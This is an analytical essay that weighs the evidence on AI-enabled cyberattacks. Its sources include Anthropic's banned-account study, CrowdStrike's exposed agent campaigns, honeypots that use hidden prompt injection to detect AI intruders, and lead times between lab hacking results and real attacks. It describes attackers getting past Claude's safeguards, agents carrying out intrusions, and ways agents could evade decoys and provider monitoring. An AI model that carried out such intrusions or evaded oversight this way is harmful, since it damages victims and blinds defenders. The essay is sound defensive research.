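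Bengio and colleagues are more cautious than CSIS and treat AI's effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks as uncertain, which is the better reading of the statistics. CrowdStrike's 4 percent figure makes it unlikely that AI had multiplied the intrusions detected among its customers by mid-2026, but it fits either a moderate increase that better defences offset or almost no effect. The claim that AI's effect is modest deserves some weight because it comes from people who investigate attacks, but it rests on their judgement rather than on measurement.

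Even a sound finding that AI had added little by June 2026 could also go out of date quickly. CrowdStrike's data end on 30 June, about two months before OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack for them, so the finding would be weak reassurance about the following winter.

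## What can be seen between the laboratory and the breach report?

Some evidence about attackers' use of AI is more realistic than a test score and more recent than an annual report. AI providers keep logs of what their users ask for, and security companies sometimes find attackers' tools. Researchers run decoy computers to attract intruders, and defenders publish flaws that AI has found in real software. Each source covers only some attackers or some part of an attack.

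| Signal | What people observe | Delay before the public learns of it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider misuse records | Requests that attackers send to a hosted model | 2 to 15 months in Anthropic's study | Attackers the provider does not notice, and everyone using other models |
| Exposed tooling | The attacker's own AI set-up | 2 to 6 months for CrowdStrike's four campaigns | Attackers who secure their servers |
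| Decoys | Commands an intruder issues on a fake target | Almost none if the results appear live | Attackers who pick their targets or recognise decoys |
| Flaws found by defenders | Weaknesses that AI finds in real software | Varies, but can come before attackers get the model | Every other part of an attack |

### Accounts that a provider has banned

A provider can often see an attack while someone is still preparing it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives the full account of Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts. Users of 574 accounts (69 percent) had asked Claude for help developing attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) involved lateral movement, or moving between machines inside a victim's network. A provider that bans someone at the malware stage may be acting before there is a victim.

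Guru and colleagues studied accounts that Anthropic banned in the year ending in March 2026, keeping only those with enough detail to classify using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. An account banned after one or two requests would rarely have left that much detail, so the sample probably leans towards heavier users.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help and through which interface, and up to 30 for actual or potential damage. They added the three parts, whereas traditional risk formulas multiply them. Multiplying would give a zero to someone who had built working malware but not yet used it. Adding therefore suits early warning better, but they point out that the scores do not predict whether an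 attack will succeed.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Attackers' requests also shifted towards steps taken inside a network. Account discovery, in which an intruder lists a system's users, rose by 8.9 percent and automated data theft by 6.2 percent, while the development of attack tools fell by 12 percent and phishing by 8.6 percent.

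These shifts are small compared with the jump in the ratings, and the median number of techniques per account stayed at 16. The ratings may have jumped because many accounts had scored just below the cut-off for medium risk, so a modest increase moved them above it. If the scores followed a bell curve, an increase of about 0.6 standard deviations would raise the share of accounts above the cut-off from 33 to 56 percent.

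Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise. It could account for all of it. Suppose that in each half of the year 1,000 malicious accounts were active and 330 of them were medium risk or higher. If 40 percent of all accounts entered the study in the first half, the riskier ones would make up 33 percent of the sample. If 50 percent of the riskier accounts but only 20 percent of the others entered it in the second half, their share would rise to 55 percent, even though attackers had not changed. Riskier accounts would have to have been about 2.5 times as likely as the others to be detected and selected in the second half. That is a large shift for one year, but Anthropic's investigators were learning what to look for during that time.

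The scoring could also have contributed, because it depends partly on how much the model could help. The same request may have scored higher once Anthropic released a more capable Claude, in which case attackers would have been getting more help without becoming more ambitious. The shift in techniques is better evidence that attackers changed because it doesn't depend on the scoring, though it does depend on the same selection of accounts.

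Anthropic could test the detection explanation by running its current detectors over stored logs from both halves of the year. Comparisons with future studies will be harder to interpret because the company has since expanded its detection of the techniques that go with high scores. It should therefore find more high-risk accounts next time even if their number has not grown.

The study also found that two common ways of assessing an attacker are weakly related to the risk score. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, and technical skill had one of 0.28 with the score's other components, so each accounts for only 7 or 8 percent of the variation. The espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 got the maximum score with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

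Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that involved it averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts. The scoring may account for part of this gap, because it gives such activities the most weight. The correlations are also with a score that Anthropic designed, not with damage to victims, so they don't establish that skill is a poor guide to harm.

If the accounts were spread evenly over the year, the average one was about eight and a half months old when the study came out. That is less than Verizon's average of just over a year, but still a long delay for organisations that rely on published findings. Anthropic can act as soon as it notices an account, and it says it shares technical indicators with government and industry partners on an ongoing basis, so a record that gives the provider useful warning can give the public almost none.

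### Attackers who left their tools in the open

On 21 October 2026 CrowdStrike described four attackers it had traced between May and August. All four had used Claude Code to choose and execute steps in their attacks. According to Columbus, CrowdStrike could see the agents at work because each attacker had "left their offensive agent frameworks exposed via open directories", server folders that anyone can browse. The Russian-language news site kv.by, in *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер*, and the Japanese site Mynavi News give details of each campaign.

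| Attacker | How the attacker ran the AI | Known victims |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and English speaker | One agent chose the next step and another carried it out | At least 15 healthcare organisations in Argentina |
| Probably a Chinese speaker | Two set-ups, one almost autonomous and one that divided the work among specialised agents | Government bodies in two countries |
| Indonesian with limited skill | 819 "skills", or packaged instructions, mostly from public repositories | Several Indonesian government domains and some private organisations |
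| Russian-speaking group | A seven-stage workflow that started with a single command | A US supplier of customer-management software and a government domain |

An exposed directory can show whether AI carried out the attack and how much a person had to do, which a victim's logs usually cannot. The Indonesian attacker, for example, sometimes had to prompt the model manually to keep trying to get past a defence. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports that two of the four attackers had sophisticated software around the model and two had simple software. The two with simple software still broke into numerous organisations, so CrowdStrike concluded that engineering complexity is not the main barrier to running such campaigns at scale.

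CrowdStrike found these attackers because they were careless, so they are probably not typical. Suppose that 20 of 100 attackers who use AI agents are careless and each have a 20 percent chance of leaving a directory open, while the other 80 each have a 1 percent chance. Investigators would find an average of 4 careless attackers and 0.8 careful ones. Careless attackers would then make up more than four fifths of the known cases, though they are only a fifth of all the attackers.

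The fact that these four attackers used Claude Code doesn't show that nearly all such attackers do. A random sample of four could all have used it even if the true share were about half, and this sample was not random. The four campaigns also don't show how many other unskilled people tried the same thing and failed.

Because of this selection, the cases are a poor guide to how common agentic attacks are, but they are reasonable evidence of the minimum that attackers can do with agents. If someone with limited skill, who couldn't secure their own server, broke into government domains, a more careful attacker with the same tools could probably do at least as much.

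CrowdStrike judges with moderate confidence that AI agents are turning basic intrusions into a commodity, and expects that within 12 months attackers with little skill may run campaigns on the scale of organised criminal or state-linked groups. The Indonesian case makes this plausible, but forecasting how many people will run such campaigns requires a count of attacks over time.

CrowdStrike has begun to publish counts of agentic intrusions. According to Columbus, its tally for the second half of 2026 was already triple the first-half figure after less than four months. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports roughly 45 agentic attacks in September and 126 in October, before the month had ended. These figures are months more recent than those in an annual report and are much better evidence of growth than four cases. But CrowdStrike was also getting better at recognising agents during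 those months, and the totals depend on whether it counts a campaign against many organisations once or many times.

Exposed tools are usually a coincident indicator, because investigators tend to find them during or after the attacks, but they can be found earlier. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes how Check Point Research, the research arm of a security company, monitored the infrastructure of an attacker who was still developing malware called VoidLink. The researchers used internal documents and code they found there to reconstruct how and when the attacker had used AI. Finding malware at that stage gives defenders time to prepare, but they can't count on it because it depends on luck.

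### Decoys for AI intruders

A honeypot is a decoy computer that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so anyone who tries to get in is probably an attacker. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, adapted one to detect AI agents. They hid instructions for language models, a technique called prompt injection, in a deliberately vulnerable server that accepted remote logins.

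The method tests whether an intruder follows hidden instructions and how quickly it responds. An ordinary attack script can't follow instructions written in English, so an intruder that follows them is either a person or a language model. A person needs time to read and type, so a very fast response suggests a model. For example, the agent that attacked one of Amazon's decoys in July 2026 could respond in under half a second.

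In about three months the decoy recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents, or roughly one per million attempts. That ratio is a poor measure of the danger, because simple scripts try passwords on huge numbers of machines. An agent making 20 well-chosen attempts may be a greater threat than a script making a million poor ones. The figures also date from 2024, before the agentic campaigns described above.

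Eight agents are also too few to show a trend. Even if the decoy had caught 16 in the following three months, the increase could still have been chance. A split at least that uneven would occur about one time in seven if the true rate had stayed the same. Hundreds of decoys around the world would show a trend much more clearly than one.

Honeypots do have the great advantage of speed. Reworr and Volkov posted their results on a public dashboard in real time, so the publication delay was close to zero. An attack on a decoy also harms nobody, so researchers can learn about a new kind of agent without waiting for a victim to report it.

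Later researchers have built decoys that do more than count agents. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes several. AgentSnare adds fake files and services during the attack, based on what the agent has done so far. AgentTrap gives fake responses that build on one another. Both are meant to keep the agent busy and away from the real target, but neither identifies the model behind the agent.

Another system, BlackSea, can identify the model an attacker is using. It leaves booby-trapped files on the decoy, and when the attacker's machine runs one, the defender can run code on that machine and collect evidence. This evidence would show whether attackers were moving from hosted models to open-weight ones. But collecting it means breaking into somebody else's computer, which could be illegal for a private company in many countries.

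A decoy that waits on the internet mainly attracts attackers who try every machine they can find. A spy who wants one company's secrets has no reason to visit the decoy. Attackers can also teach their agents to avoid decoys, and *Say Shibboleth* cites work in which agents skipped any machine they suspected of being one. Suppose 100 agents reach a decoy in one month and 10 recognise it and leave. If 200 arrive in the same month a year later and 120 leave, the number caught falls from 90 to 80, even though the number of agents has doubled.

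Defenders can use language models to make their decoys more convincing. *Honeyval* (2026) compares web decoys whose responses come from a language model with decoys that follow fixed rules. The model-driven decoys kept most attacking agents occupied for significantly longer and largely fooled them. Agents that recognised a decoy commonly pointed to inconsistencies, such as a response that conflicted with an earlier one. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, so decoys may improve along with the agents they are meant to catch. These were controlled tests, though, and real attackers may use stronger agents or prepare them better.

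### What defenders' discoveries indicate about attackers

Finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill whether the goal is to repair or exploit it. So when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found large numbers of flaws in well-defended software, many observers took this as a warning about attackers. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* describes the dispute that followed over Anthropic's motives, the importance of the flaws, and whether smaller models could have found them.

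Anthropic has a commercial interest in making its models look powerful, but the people who maintain the software can check each reported flaw and reject the false ones. That interest matters more for what the company might leave out, such as how many reports were wrong, how much the search cost and how much human experts helped. An attacker would have to sort through the wrong reports, pay for the search and supply the expertise.

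How much a flaw matters depends on whether an attacker can use it. Some flaws only crash a program, some are in code that outsiders can't reach, and some are useless unless the attacker also has a second flaw. Several hundred flaws could therefore pose a serious threat or a minor one. Counting only the flaws with a working exploit against software in its normal configuration would give a more valid indicator than counting all flaws.

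If smaller models could find the same flaws, Mythos Preview was less of a leap than it seemed. But attackers would then be a greater concern, because many of them can already use smaller models, and the warning would have come late. How the smaller model is tested matters, because finding a flaw is much easier when the model is given the few lines of code that contain it than when it has to search a whole program.

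The same essay reproduces a chart of AI models' combined scores on hacking benchmarks from *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, an assessment by the research organisation Epoch AI. Such a chart can help show whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend on tests, but not how much the flaws matter, which depends on the software and on who can reach it.

Success in defence is an imperfect guide to attack for other reasons too. Defenders often have the source code and permission to test, and they usually work within a narrow scope with nobody trying to stop them. They can also repair what they find. If a model finds 100 flaws and maintainers fix 90 before attackers get a similar model, only 10 remain useful to attackers against updated systems, although organisations that are slow to install updates will still be exposed to the other 90. The software may therefore be safer after a high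 count of discoveries.

Recent agentic attacks also depended little on unknown flaws. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that the agents use methods defenders already know, only faster and in greater volume. Someone watching only for new flaws would have had no reason to expect such attacks. The September attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure did begin with two previously unknown flaws before AI agents took over, but nothing in Columbus's account suggests that AI found them.

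Defenders' discoveries are therefore weak evidence about whether attackers can enter a particular organisation, stay hidden and get what they want.

### How long will these signals last?

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that within a few years defenders may lose much of their ability to see how attackers use AI, especially the most sophisticated attackers. It focuses mainly on model providers' logs, which contain the clearest evidence but which attackers can avoid by switching to an open-weight model. According to the essay, attackers are likely to leave hosted models if open-weight ones become about as cost-effective, if safeguards interfere too often, or if most attacks don't need the best models.

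Anthropic now blocks some malicious requests in real time on its most capable models. This should prevent some attacks, but it also gives attackers a reason to go where Anthropic can't observe them. A provider that let suspicious users continue would learn more about them, but its model might help them harm someone in the meantime.

The four exposed campaigns are evidence that the move had not gone very far by the summer of 2026. All four attackers got round Claude's safeguards and kept using it, and the probable Chinese speaker even reached it through a Chinese proxy service, so they evidently thought hosted models were worth some trouble. By October, however, a group linked to China was attacking more than 200 organisations with an AI framework called ARTEX, which ran mainly on a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters.

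CrowdStrike still recovered transcripts of the instructions that an operator gave in that campaign. Changing models hides an attacker from the former provider, but the attacker still has to access victims' machines and run servers, and investigators can find traces in both places. Losing providers' logs would therefore make attacks harder to detect and often delay their discovery, but investigators could still find them.

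Attackers can also split an attack among several providers. If one model scouts the target, a second writes the malware and a third sorts the stolen data, each provider sees only one part, which may look harmless. The essay proposes an exchange in which AI providers, cloud companies and others would pool their signals for the public's benefit. This could link the parts of an attack, but only across the companies that join, and attackers could still run the most revealing step on their own model. Splitting the work also takes effort, which may put off the least skilled attackers.

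Criminals and tool developers can leave public channels more easily. Researchers learn from underground forums which AI tools criminals want and what they will pay for them, and they can download and test open-source attack tools. According to the essay, some criminals are likely to move to private chats and some developers to stop publishing, and the maker of one open-source tool, HexStrike-AI, withheld parts of it for fear of helping attackers. These moves would mainly reduce what researchers know about ordinary criminals, because sophisticated groups rarely shared much in public.

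Better models may also learn to hide that they are models. An agent could imitate a person by slowing down, but if it went from 1,500 commands an hour to 40, which Meyers gives as the upper end for a typical human intruder, it would lose about 97 percent of its speed. Its operator could make up for this by attacking some 37 organisations at once, but each attack would still run at a human pace. Slowing down therefore suits a patient attacker better than one who has to finish before the victim responds.

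The fragility argument is strongest for skilled and patient attackers, who can run their own models and have good reason to stay hidden. It is weaker for the unskilled attackers CrowdStrike expects to join them, because many will use whatever is easiest and some will leave directories open. Investigators may therefore see more agentic attacks each year, but those they see may become less typical of the most dangerous ones.

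Providers could measure how much attacker activity they are losing sight of. If a provider bans fewer attackers, they may have stopped attacking or just stopped using that provider. To tell the difference, investigators can take attacks they have reconstructed by other means and check how many appear in the provider's logs. If the logs contained eight in ten of those attacks one year and three in ten the next, a fall in bans would not show that attacks had declined. Investigators could start with CrowdStrike's four campaigns, because all of them ran on Claude Code. Anthropic could say how many of the four it had already noticed, but it had not responded to questions when Columbus's article appeared.

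## How long after a laboratory result did the real attacks come?

By December 2026, investigators had dated enough attacks by AI agents to compare them with earlier laboratory results. A test's lead time is the interval between its result and the first similar attack. These intervals are the most direct evidence of whether hacking tests work as leading indicators.

### The matching rule

The intervals depend heavily on which attacks count as matching a laboratory result. Each interval starts in the month when the result became public and ends when an attacker first used an AI agent for the same kind of task against an organisation that had not agreed to it. An attack counts even if people chose the targets and steered the agent, as they did in most of the known cases. The end date is when the earliest activity known to investigators took place, not when they reported it. The Hugging Face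 breach does not count because the agents belonged to OpenAI's testers, not to an attacker.

A leading indicator should predict a rise in attacks, not just the first attack. The table therefore has a separate row for when several unrelated groups were attacking in the same way. The record contains enough evidence to fill in that row only for intrusions into whole networks.

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign. ARTEX is an open-source attack framework that several groups used in the second half of 2026.

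| Laboratory result | Published | Real counterpart | First known activity | Disclosed | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hacks test websites | February 2024 | GTG-1002 | Mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | 19 months |
| Agent exploits published flaws in real software | April 2024 | A server that turned new patches into attacks | Quarter before the disclosure | 17 November 2026 | About 30 months |
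| AI finds an unknown flaw | February 2024 or April 2026 | Criminals' AI-built exploit | By May 2026 | May 2026 | At most 27 months, or at most 1 |
| Model completes The Last Ones | April 2026 | First use: GTG-1002 | Mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | Minus 7 months |
| Model completes The Last Ones | April 2026 | Several groups, including users of ARTEX | By August 2026, with a surge in October | Mostly October 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
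| Model completes Cooling Tower | May 2026 | None known | | | Over 6 months so far |
| Models solve Zero Energy | 1 December 2026 | None known | | | Only just begun |

The timing of the real attacks ranges from 7 months before the laboratory result to about 30 months after it. Some of that spread reflects real differences between the cases, and some comes from uncertain dates and from attacks that only loosely match the laboratory result.

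### Test websites and GTG-1002

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) built 15 sandboxed websites, each with a different vulnerability. Their agents could use a browser, a command line and six public documents about web hacking. Each agent had five attempts of up to ten minutes at every site, with no human help. The GPT-4 agent succeeded at least once on 11 of the 15 sites and in 43 percent of all attempts. The GPT-3.5 agent succeeded on one site, and the agents that used eight open-source models succeeded on none.

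The researchers then ran the GPT-4 agent on about 50 real websites, chosen because they were old and probably neglected. It found one flaw, on a site that held no personal information. Some of the sites may have had no flaws, so this success rate is not directly comparable with the one from the sandbox. But the result suggests that in early 2024 the agent was much less useful outside the sandbox.

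In an account reposted by VUB, a university in Brussels, Anthropic says it detected the GTG-1002 campaign in mid-September 2025. That was 19 months after the website experiments. The campaign targeted roughly 30 technology, finance and chemical companies and government agencies, according to KIRO 7's *Sci-fi meets espionage as cyber criminals use a popular AI platform*.

Choosing a different early demonstration changes this figure only a little. The lead time is 23 months if counted from *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), which tested whether models could raise their own privileges on a Linux machine. It is 17 months if counted from *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), which called earlier work on autonomous hacking "toy" exercises and used real software flaws instead.

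The choice of task changes the lead time far more. Breaking into one website is a small part of an espionage campaign, and the closest laboratory equivalent of a whole intrusion is a range called The Last Ones. GTG-1002's attacks came 19 months after the laboratory result for breaking into a website, but seven months before any model completed The Last Ones.

Lack of access to a suitable model doesn't explain the 19-month delay. Fang and colleagues found that OpenAI's public interface did not block the hacking, and they estimated the cost at $9.81 per website, compared with about $80 for a human analyst. Perhaps the agents were too unreliable on real targets, as the search of 50 websites suggests. Attackers may also have used agents earlier without anyone noticing, in which case the true lead time was shorter.

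The extent of GTG-1002's automation is disputable too. Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work depends on how one counts steps. If a model issued 990 commands and a person made ten decisions, AI would have taken 99 percent of the steps, yet the attack might have failed without any one of those decisions. Anthropic also holds the logs, so outsiders can't easily repeat the count. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that a year later, Rohit Nambiar of Google's Threat Intelligence Group still saw no evidence of any hacking without human involvement.

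### The Last Ones and the attacks of 2026

AI-assisted intrusions into whole networks were already under way when AISI published its result in April 2026. GTG-1002 was one, and ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI & Quantum Computing* (2026) describes another, which the security company Sysdig reported in February. The attacker used language models to do reconnaissance, write code and make decisions, and gained administrative control of an Amazon cloud environment in under eight minutes.

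After April, the attacks spread to more groups. CrowdStrike traced its four exposed campaigns between May and August. ExecutiveBiz reports an attack on Taiwanese government systems from 1 to 4 July, which the Israeli security company Dream called "near-autonomous". Suspected Chinese operatives assigned each of their agents a target and a technique, launched 12 waves of attacks, took over 85 government accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records.

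ARTEX then made this kind of attack easier to copy. It is a harness, or scaffold, that gives the model a command line, a shared record of what its agents have found, and a planner that divides the intrusion among them. The FBI says attackers were misusing ARTEX by August 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). Google's investigators had seen several groups, including extortionists, use it since late August.

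The first publicly known ARTEX campaign ran from late September to early October. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026) reports that one attacker, probably a financially motivated Chinese speaker, stole data from several South Korean financial firms. The FBI estimates that about 67,000 people were affected. CrowdStrike published its findings on 7 October, and the developer withdrew the code the next day, but copies kept circulating.

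On 2 November, Kaspersky, a Russian security company, described an attack that resembles The Last Ones more closely than any of these. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the attackers broke into educational institutions by hand and later installed a different AI framework, CyberStrikeAI. The agent therefore started inside the network, as a model does in The Last Ones. It spent about five hours mapping the network and controlled the main administrator accounts three to four days after it was deployed. The news report doesn't say when the attack took place, so it can't be used to estimate lead time.

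### How many of the targets did Vapor Panda break into?

Vapor Panda is CrowdStrike's name for a Chinese espionage group it has tracked since 2021. The group began using ARTEX on 17 October 2026 and attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, all from a single controller. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies, and US defence and semiconductor firms.

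CrowdStrike has given two different figures for how many attacks succeeded. Its published account confirms activity after the break-in at nine organisations, where the group installed a backdoor. According to The Vanguard USA, the company also told the news site CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 targets. The larger figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the intrusion succeeded. The success rate was therefore about 70 percent if all of the roughly 140 are counted, and under 5 percent if only the nine confirmed cases are.

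The true number could be well above nine. CrowdStrike can see the most on machines that run its software, and in one case the operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without that software. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) adds that the controller exposed the attackers' files and transcripts only intermittently, so CrowdStrike probably missed some of them.

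The number of organisations could also be well below 140. Bot Mutiny notes that CrowdStrike cites no confirmation from a victim or a government. If the moderate-confidence cases are based partly on the agents' own records of success, some may be wrong. In the university test of AI agents and professionals, only 55 percent of the findings from the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS were valid. Applying that rate to the 140 organisations would leave 77.

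The dispute hardly affects the measured lead time, because one confirmed intrusion is enough to date the attack, but it does matter for judging how much harm the test result should have led people to expect.

Microsoft's account of another ARTEX campaign has caused similar confusion. Microsoft attributes this campaign to Storm-0940, a Chinese state-aligned group that stole credentials from ConnectWise, a supplier of IT management software, and then targeted its customers. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) quotes Microsoft's post as saying that the group used ARTEX "to attempt to sign-in to more than 2,250 tenants", or customer accounts. CyberScoop reported that the group used ARTEX "to reach" them, and the FBI's alert said the compromise gave access to all of them.

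The headline of Infobae's *Hackers vinculados a China usaron un sistema de IA* (2026) described the attempts as breaches of more than 2,250 companies, but the article reports that the security company Huntress examined almost 1,000 corporate accounts and confirmed unauthorised entry in 162. Microsoft wrote that most of the group's targeting failed. Researchers who match these attacks to a test should use confirmed entries, because an agent can make thousands of attempts even if it is bad at hacking.

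### What people contributed

Neither the Vapor Panda case nor the Storm-0940 case shows that a model working alone could do to a real organisation what Mythos Preview did in The Last Ones. Help Net Security reports that a person gave Vapor Panda's agent written instructions in Chinese at decision points. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 export from the mail server containing keys that the organisation had probably never changed. The agent used them to forge an administrator's credentials and read mailboxes. It found the internal network's remote-access settings in a sent message, and the operator supplied another leaked key.

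In that attack, the agent carried out a series of skilled steps, but the person supplied the way in. The agent found more on its own at a pharmaceutical company, where it combined a login message that lacked a valid signature with a flaw in how a server read files. This gave it access to the service that issues credentials to cloud machines, and it worked its way up to an administrator account.

The laboratory test and the real attack also used different amounts of computing. AISI capped each attempt at The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens in a single intrusion, 14 times as many. Testers and attackers may count repeated text differently, but the gap is large enough to matter.

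### From 45 attacks to 126

The closest thing to a measured rise is CrowdStrike's monthly count of agentic attacks, which went from roughly 45 in September to 126 in part of October. If the October count ran to the 29th, when CrowdStrike published its report, the daily rate nearly tripled, from 1.5 to 4.3, an increase that chance alone would almost never produce.

It is unclear what CrowdStrike counted as one attack. Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 organisations in October, so counting each target separately would have put the total above 126 from that campaign alone. CrowdStrike must therefore have grouped targets into larger operations, left out targets it could not observe, or stopped counting earlier in the month. If it grouped targets, 126 attacks could mean many hundreds of targets.

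Better detection may also have raised the October figure. CrowdStrike could check this by searching its September records for traces of ARTEX. If that search raised the September count from 45 to, say, 90, much of the apparent growth would disappear.

If the rise is real, it came six months after AISI's April result. That is the best available figure for the lead time between a laboratory test and a rise in attacks, but it depends on two months of data from one company.

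### Unknown flaws and automated exploits

In May 2026 Google announced that it had stopped criminals who had used AI to find and target a previously unknown software flaw, the first known case of its kind. According to Semafor's *‘The new era is here’*, the flaw could have let them bypass two-factor authentication, the second check that many services require after a password. Google warned the software's maker in time, so the attack date in this pair is the date of an attempt rather than of actual harm.

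John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat group, doubted that the disclosed case was the first. In remarks quoted by ExecutiveBiz, he said the group had "finally uncovered some evidence this is happening". The disclosure date is therefore only the latest possible date for first use.

The laboratory date is just as hard to determine. The website flaw that the GPT-4 agent found in February 2024 was unknown to the site's owner, but a flaw in one neglected website is a poor match for one in a product that many organisations use. Mythos Preview's discoveries, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, are a much closer match, and counting from them gives a lead time of a month at most. The criminals had probably begun their work before the announcement, so defenders would have had little or no warning. The lead time ranges from one to 27 months depending on which result is used, so this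 pair can't support any particular estimate.

Exploiting published flaws gives a better match. These flaws are sometimes called one-day vulnerabilities, because they are public but many users have not yet installed the patch. The 2024 paper on them showed that agents could exploit them in real software. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes an exposed server on which attackers had automated the whole process. Their software, exploit_agent, compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw it had fixed, wrote an exploit and ran it. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop.

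That came about 30 months after the paper. The set-up was called a "pilot" in a configuration file, so the attackers may still have been testing it. The server also held data stolen from victims, but the automated exploits may not have obtained it. There may have been earlier attacks of this kind. iTnews reports that in 2025 attackers on underground forums claimed to have used another AI framework, HexStrike AI, on flaws within hours of their disclosure. If the claim was true, the lead time was 20 months or less.

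The makers of PHP, a widely used programming language for websites, patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, and people then posted hundreds of non-working exploits for those flaws. Dating the first AI-built exploit by the first public claim would often give the wrong date.

### Why the clock may start with open-weight models

The rule counts from the date testers publish, but few attackers could get access to Mythos Preview then, and ARTEX's users relied mainly on DeepSeek's open-weight models. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) names DeepSeek and another commercial model as the ones used in Vapor Panda's campaign. The South Korean campaign mainly used DeepSeek v4.1-flash.

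The FBI found that DeepSeek's Flash models were dominant on the attacker-controlled ARTEX systems. It attributed this to the models' ability, their low cost and their lack of visible safeguards when the user presents the work as penetration testing. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said Vapor Panda may also have saved money by running models on its own machines, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

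For attackers like these, the relevant date is when an open-weight model can do what the frontier model did in the laboratory. Lyptus, a research group, measured the lag between frontier and open-weight models at 5.7 months. In July 2026, AISI estimated it at four to seven months. Mythos Preview was announced on 7 April 2026, so a comparable open-weight model would arrive between early August and early November by AISI's estimate, and in late September by Lyptus's.

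The ARTEX attacks fit this window closely. They began by August and surged in October, so attacks seem to have risen about as soon as open-weight models could have caught up. If so, nearly all of the warning time came from the open-weight lag, and it is getting shorter, because AISI's estimate of the lag for 2025 was six to ten months.

Nobody has shown that DeepSeek's Flash models could complete The Last Ones. They are cheap, fast models, not DeepSeek's strongest, and ARTEX's users combined them with familiar techniques and human direction. Attacks may have increased in autumn because someone had published a convenient harness. If so, the increase might have come at the same time even if open-weight models had not improved.

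AISI could test the two explanations by running DeepSeek v4.1-flash on The Last Ones, with and without ARTEX. If the model completed the range with a simple scaffold, that would support the open-weight explanation. If it succeeded only with ARTEX, the harness would explain much of the success. If it failed even with the budget that Vapor Panda used, the October attacks were probably not the harm that the April result signalled, and their timing would be a coincidence.

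Earlier attacks with DeepSeek also suggest a gradual change. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who had a DeepSeek model search autonomously for vulnerable targets, but who exploited flaws by hand in the intrusions with confirmed effects. Deepwatch, another security company, described suspected state-sponsored attackers who used a larger DeepSeek model for reasoning and Claude Code to issue commands.

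Attackers can get a capable model without open weights. GTG-1002 used Claude on Anthropic's own servers, so its clock started once Anthropic offered a capable enough version and the group got past the safeguards. Other attackers steal access to hosted models. Google's investigators dealt with intruders who ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day on a victim's AI account, and Amazon's decoys recorded ARTEX agents stealing login keys for AI services to fund the search for more keys. The clock therefore starts when attackers can first use a comparable model, whether open-weight or hosted.

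### What so few pairs can support

Any recent result that has a match must have a short lead time, so the table is weak evidence that lead times are shrinking. The lead times were 19 and 30 months for results published in 2024, and between four and six months for a result from April 2026. But the April 2026 result was only eight months old in December 2026, so no attack could yet have followed it by 19 months.

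A fairer comparison of old and new results counts only matching attacks that came within eight months of each result. No known attack in that time matched either the website experiments of February 2024 or the work on published flaws two months later. Of AISI's two range results from spring 2026, one was followed by attacks from several groups within eight months and the other was not. A difference of one case is far too small to show a trend.

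Leaving out the results that have no match yet would also bias the average. Suppose ten laboratory results are published on the same day. Attacks follow two of them after six months and three after two years, and none ever follow the other five. A year after publication, a list of matched pairs would contain only the first two and would give a typical lead time of six months. Cooling Tower and Zero Energy therefore belong in the table, even though they have no match yet. Cooling Tower tests attacks on industrial equipment. The attack on Taiwan also affected energy companies, but the account of it doesn't indicate that the agents controlled any machinery.

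Undiscovered attacks have the opposite effect, making the estimates too long. If investigators missed an earlier attack, the true lead time is shorter than the one in the table and may even be negative.

A further weakness is that people pair laboratory results with attacks only after the attacks happen. Laboratories publish dozens of hacking results a year, so almost any attack will resemble one published a few months earlier. This selection also leaves out false alarms, because people tend to forget worrying results that no attack followed.

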